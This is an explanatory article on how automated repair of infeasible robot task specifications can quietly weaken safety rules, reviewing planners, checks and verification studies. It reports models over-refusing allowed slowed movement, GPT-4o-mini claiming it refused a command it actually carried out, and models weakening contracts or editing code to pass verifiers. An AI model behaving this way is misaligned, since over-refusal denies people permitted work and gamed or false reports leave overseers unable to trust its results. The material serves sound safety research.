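Suppose a headwind keeps the drone from reaching the third area in time, and the repair extends that deadline to 80 seconds. The avoidance rules still end at 60 seconds. After that, the drone is allowed to fly through any no-fly zone, although the person who gave the instruction surely meant the rules to cover the whole flight.

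A program that looks for the smallest change will tend to find this gap. Suppose the third area lies behind a no-fly zone, and the drone needs 95 seconds to reach it by flying around the zone but only 80 by flying through, entering the zone at second 65. Flying around requires a 35-second extension and flying through requires only 20, so the drone flies through the zone under the minimal revision.

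The remedy is to make the avoidance window last until the mission ends, whenever that is. Ping and colleagues did something similar in their simulated repair, where the obstacle rule covers the whole planning horizon, not just the time up to the deadline.

### A gate that opens without a permit

In another of their simulated tasks, a drone must visit an authorisation region before it may pass through a restricted gate. Write *k* for "the drone is in the authorisation region" and *d* for "the drone is in the gate". The formula is

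¬d U k

The formula ¬d U *k* forbids the drone to enter before it is authorised and requires it to get authorised at some point. If the drone can't reach the authorisation region, the task is infeasible. Software that drops the authorisation subgoal by replacing *k* with "true" also removes the prohibition, because ¬d U true holds from the start. A repair that looks harmless therefore allows the drone to enter without authorisation.

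Kim and colleagues' method can weaken a safety rule by deleting a single literal, *k*, from the transition that marks the drone as authorised. An edit system has the same effect if a user lets the robot skip *k* for a penalty, because the task then advances as though the visit had happened. Widening the authorisation region until it includes the drone's starting point also weakens the rule. The repair by Ping and colleagues does not change safety rules, but they don't say whether an authorisation region would count as a safety rule.

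A correct repair keeps the prohibition and drops only the demand:

(¬d U k) ∨ G ¬d

This is the *weak until*. The drone no longer has to get authorised, but it has to stay out of the gate until it is authorised. If its target lies beyond the gate, the task is still infeasible, and the program should report that.

### Unwritten margins and small steps

Widening a target region is risky when its original size kept the robot away from a hazard. Suppose an oxygen store is 16 metres from the linen cupboard at ward B, and trolleys should stay at least 5 metres from the store. Nobody wrote that rule down, because the hospital robot's target region extended only 10 metres from the cupboard, which left 6 metres between the region and the store. If a repair widens the region by 3 metres, the robot may leave a trolley 3 metres from the oxygen. If the 5-metre margin had been a separate hard constraint,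 the planner would have enforced it however large the region became.

Small cuts to a protective limit can add up, just as small deadline extensions can. Suppose a robot must stay at least 2 metres from people, and a program may reduce any threshold by up to 10% per repair. Seven repairs of 10% each would reduce the distance to 2 × 0.9⁷, or about 0.96 metres, which is less than half the original, even though each repair was allowed. Here too, the program should measure each change from the original threshold.

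The method of Wu and Lyu measures slack from the original threshold each time it plans, so its thresholds don't shrink step by step. But the time a car spends breaking the rule can still build up, because each planning period starts with a fresh calculation. Within a period, the margin of an "always" rule is its margin at the worst moment, so a car that stays 1 metre too close throughout needs no more slack than one that does so for an instant.

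### A planner that removes rules

RuleGraph, a planner for robots that a language model controls, treats the conflict between rules and tasks more openly. Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, designed it for long instructions in which most subtasks are harmless and some are not. Earlier safety systems accept or refuse the whole instruction. RuleGraph drops the unsafe subtasks and carries out the rest:

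1. A language model turns six general principles, such as never harming anyone and keeping exits clear, into specific rules for the objects in the building. It does this before it reads the instruction. One such rule is never to touch a person while holding a knife.
2. The model splits the instruction into subtasks and judges whether each is legitimate. If several harmless subtasks would be dangerous together, it removes the smallest set that breaks the combination.
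3. It selects the rules relevant to the instruction, then filters out any rule that would make a legitimate subtask impossible.
4. It writes a goal based on the legitimate subtasks and checks that achieving it would be safe.
5. For each remaining rule, it drafts a plan that reaches the goal without breaking that rule. It then combines the plans two at a time until a single plan satisfies all the remaining rules. A separate judge checks each draft without reading the planner's justification, so a persuasive argument can't rescue an unsafe plan.
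6. If a draft still breaks a rule after seven attempts, the model revises the goal and starts again, or refuses.

Taheri and colleagues tested RuleGraph with GPT-4o on 97 long instructions, most of which mixed legitimate subtasks with a harmful one. RuleGraph handled 81 correctly, completing every legitimate subtask and nothing harmful. The best other system handled 19. None of RuleGraph's plans caused the harm in question. When the researchers replaced the separate plans with a single plan that had to satisfy all the rules at once, it handled 65 correctly and produced two harmful plans. It also carried out every instruction in a set of 40 entirely safe ones.

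The filter in step 3 matters most for revision. Taheri and colleagues say that keeping the rules it removes would prevent the robot from doing legitimate work. This makes some sense, because a model that writes rules from a list of objects will sometimes write rules that are too broad, such as "Never switch on the oven", which would rule out cooking.

But an infeasible specification often contains a rule that blocks a legitimate task. For example, delivering linen is legitimate, but if builders have closed every route except corridor C, the rule against entering C makes the delivery impossible. As described, the filter would remove the corridor rule. The later checks use the filtered list, so the judge would not detect that the rule is missing. The check in step 4 might still catch the problem, but it tests whether the state the robot brings about is safe, and having linen on ward B is safe.

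Taheri and colleagues tested the system without the separate plans but not without the filter, and they don't report how many rules the filter removed. Their results therefore show that the whole system works well on these instructions, but not that the filter is safe. A more cautious version would list the rules marked for removal and let the user review each one.

### When the robot is stricter than its rules

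The filter addresses a real problem, since a robot that refuses too much is of little use. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) measured excessive refusal in language models that choose a humanoid robot's actions. The models had five safety rules. One limited the robot to 30% of its top speed when a person was within 1 metre, and another stopped it when a person was within half a metre. The others covered a disconnected camera, a low battery and the edge of the workspace.

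A typical test command is to move forward at 60% speed while a person stands 0.85 metres away. This is infeasible, and the obvious minimal revision is to move at 30%, but the models mostly refused to move at all. Each session of 100 commands included 17 where the model could slow down instead of refusing. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash slowed down for an average of 1.8 of them when it had the full conversation history. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 slowed down for none of them in three of its five sessions and for 13 to 15 in the other two.

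The table shows the results for text-only tests. "Shortened history" means the model saw only the last 20 messages and a summary of the earlier ones. "Other faults" are unnecessary refusals and skipped sensor checks.

| Model | Violations in 5 sessions, full history | Violations, shortened history | Other faults per session, full history | Other faults, shortened history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 1 | 40.6 | 22.8 |
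| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 1 | 30.8 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19 | 36 | 78.6 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 156 | 51 | near 100 | near 100 |

A larger Qwen model avoided all violations in simulation by refusing 62% of commands outright. Shortening the history reduced needless refusals in the three commercial models but nearly doubled GPT-4o-mini's violations. These are all small models, and the leading models of late 2026 would probably do better.

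The rules in this test allowed the robot to move slowly, but the models applied them too strictly. This is a reason to take the decision away from the model rather than loosen the rule, and Bajrami and colleagues recommend that ordinary software enforce hard limits. A few lines of code that cap the speed at 30% would have prevented both the refusals and the speeding. They would also react faster than the models, which took a median of 1.3 to 5.9 seconds to handle a command.

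### Four defences

The drone system of Ping and colleagues keeps safety rules off the list of requirements that the model may relax. This works however badly the model reasons, but only for rules that somebody has marked as protected. A deadline for insulin would stay on the list, so the model could still relax it.

Ranking safety rules first keeps errands from outweighing them, but it protects them fully only if the planner may also refuse the task.

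A *language inclusion check* tests whether every behaviour that satisfies the revised specification φ′ also satisfies each safety rule ψ (L(φ′) ⊆ L(ψ)). Li, Tian and Zhong (2025), in *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model*, used this check on driving directions. A language model translates the directions into an LTL formula, and a program converts the formula and the safety rule into automata. If the formula's automaton accepts a behaviour that the rule's automaton rejects, the program returns that behaviour as a counterexample. A second language model explains the counterexample, the first model rewrites the formula, and the check runs again, up to 25 times.

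Only one of 50 first translations passed. After rewriting, the system produced formulas for 36 of the 50 tasks, and Li and colleagues report that all 36 obeyed the rule. Some of the other 14 failed because the tools crashed or reached their limits, and others because no formula for the task could satisfy the rule.

The check stops the model from weakening the safety rule, but not from weakening the task. In the paper's worked example, the driver's first instruction is to go straight for 200 metres. Over three rounds of rewriting, the model got closer to passing the check by changing this to "eventually go straight for 200 metres, or never do so", which every possible trip satisfies.

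A more basic problem with the example is that the final formula, as printed, doesn't imply the rule. A car that never makes any of the listed moves and never arrives can satisfy the formula but violate the rule. Presumably the program compared something slightly different from what the article shows. The rule concerns the order of turns and reaching the destination, so the reported violation rate of 0% is weak evidence about harm.

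For a revision, the program can get the same guarantee more simply by attaching every original safety rule, unchanged, to the revised task and planning again. The combined specification implies the rules by construction, so a check is necessary only if something could have edited the rules or merged them with other requirements. Plain inclusion is also slightly too strict, since a revision can fail it because of behaviours that this robot can't perform. A planner can test for weakening directly by searching for a path that satisfies the revised specification but breaks the old rule. If it finds one, the revision has weakened the rule, and the path is an example to show the user.

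The fourth defence is to show the user what has become possible, using a few examples that break the old rules. These are more informative than a list of all new behaviours, which would include everything the revision permits, because no behaviour of this robot satisfied the original task. One planned route would also be less informative, since the robot may replan later and use a permission that the first route didn't need.

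These examples should come from the planner, not from the language model's own account. In one session run by Bajrami and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini replied that it had rejected a command to move at 50% speed with a person 0.6 metres away, but it had moved the robot at that speed.

The table assumes that someone has listed the obvious prohibitions, such as no-fly zones and the wet corridor, as safety rules.

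| Route | Basis | Hide rules from the model | Rank rules first | Check inclusion | Show the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition costs no more than an errand | Documented | Catches it | Catches it if the robot may refuse | Catches it | Catches it |
| Protective limit counts as a preference | Documented | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Only if the user knows the limit's purpose |
| Deadline outlasts the rule | Inferred | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Only if the user spots it on the route |
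| Permit disappears from an "until" | Inferred | Only if the permit is protected | Only if the "until" is a listed rule | Only if the "until" is a listed rule | Catches it if the user knows about the permit |
| Target grows into an unwritten margin | Inferred | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Only if the user spots the hazard |
| Small changes add up | Inferred | Catches it for listed rules | Only if measured from the original | Only if measured from the original | Only if measured from the original |

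The inclusion check does not detect the late deadline because the revised specification still implies the rule as written, which covers only 60 seconds. The check would detect it if the listed rule covered the whole flight.

### Rules that are wrong or missing

Hiding, ranking and checking all start from a list of formulas, so they can't protect a rule that is missing from the list or stated incorrectly in it. The program can't flag a violation of such a rule either, so at best the user may happen to notice it.

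Taheri and colleagues found such errors in RoboGuard, an earlier system in which a language model translates safety rules into LTL and a program checks the robot's plan against them. In one test, the robot was not supposed to leave an oven running with its door open, but the model wrote a formula that forbade switching the oven *off*. In another, a carbon monoxide detector had to stay plugged in. The formula forbade switching the detector off but not unplugging it, and another formula required the robot to put it on a shelf. In the main tests, RoboGuard let through 13 harmful plans, all of which Taheri and colleagues traced to faulty formulas. An inclusion check would have confirmed that a revised task still obeyed the wrong rule about the oven.

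Automatic tests catch only the most obvious translation errors. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), a translation system, rejects formulas that have faulty syntax, contradict themselves or are always true. These checks catch 28.4% of its errors, and the rest are plausible formulas with the wrong meaning. In a sample of 100 of these, 41 applied an operator to the wrong part of the sentence, and 28 confused "until" with a related operator such as weak until, which can determine whether the drone's gate stays shut. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) lists 32 cases in which the formula left out part of the requirement and 23 in which the formula could be true even though the requirement had been violated.

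One partial remedy is to withhold doubtful translations. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) does this using a threshold chosen to keep the rate of wrong formulas below a limit that the user sets. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) suggests formally verifying the translator itself, at least for a restricted form of English. Either method could reduce mistranslations, but neither can add a rule that nobody stated.

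Human experts leave out rules too. *DafnyCert* (2026) describes IronFleet, a distributed system with a formal proof of correctness. The program carried out each request exactly once, but its specification did not require this. When researchers switched off the part that removes duplicate requests, the program still passed verification.

### How often models weaken a specification

The robot studies count harmful plans and wrong formulas, but they don't measure how often a model weakens a safety rule while revising a task. The closest measurements come from verified programming, where a program called a verifier proves that code meets its specification. A function's specification, or contract, has a *precondition*, which the function may assume, and a *postcondition*, which it must guarantee.

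In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) asked three models to complete the specifications of 303 C functions so that a verifier could check them. The models received each function's contract in plain English, in formal notation, or in formal notation with extra details, and they were free to change it. The researchers then compared the 2,727 resulting contracts with the originals.

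| Form of the original contract | Weakened | Strengthened | Changed in another way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 114 of 909 | 103 | 43 |
| Formal | 2 of 909 | 25 | 23 |
| Formal with extra details | 0 of 909 | 18 | 24 |

The models weakened about one contract in eight when they started from English and almost none when they started from a formula. GPT-4o weakened 56 contracts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 43 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 17. The figures for English are less certain, because the researchers often disagreed about what an English contract meant. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that a robot system should store its safety rules as formulas and give those to the model, rather than translate the English again at every revision.

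The contracts in that study were mostly about computer memory, and the models had no infeasible task to revise. A model under pressure to produce a result may behave differently. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Tan in which weak specifications let models get a larger share of their programs verified without implementing what people wanted. A model trained to turn infeasible tasks into feasible ones would have a similar incentive, since weaker specifications are easier to satisfy.

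Blatant cheating seems to be rare, however. *Re:Form* (2025) examined 115 failures of a small model trained to write verified programs. The specification was too weak in 60 of them and trivial in only 4. The weak specifications often passed verification on their own and failed only when a program compared them with a reference specification. A verifier alone cannot judge what a specification should contain. *Spec-Harness* (2026) points out that it even accepts the postcondition "true", which any result satisfies.

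Models also sometimes edit what they should leave alone. *DafnyPro* (2026) shows a model that was supposed to add annotations to a program but instead changed the starting value of a loop. The system guards against this by comparing the code before and after. The same comparison would reveal an edited safety rule in a robot's specification. It would not reveal the weakening of the no-fly rule that ends at 60 seconds, because extending the deadline doesn't change that rule's formula.
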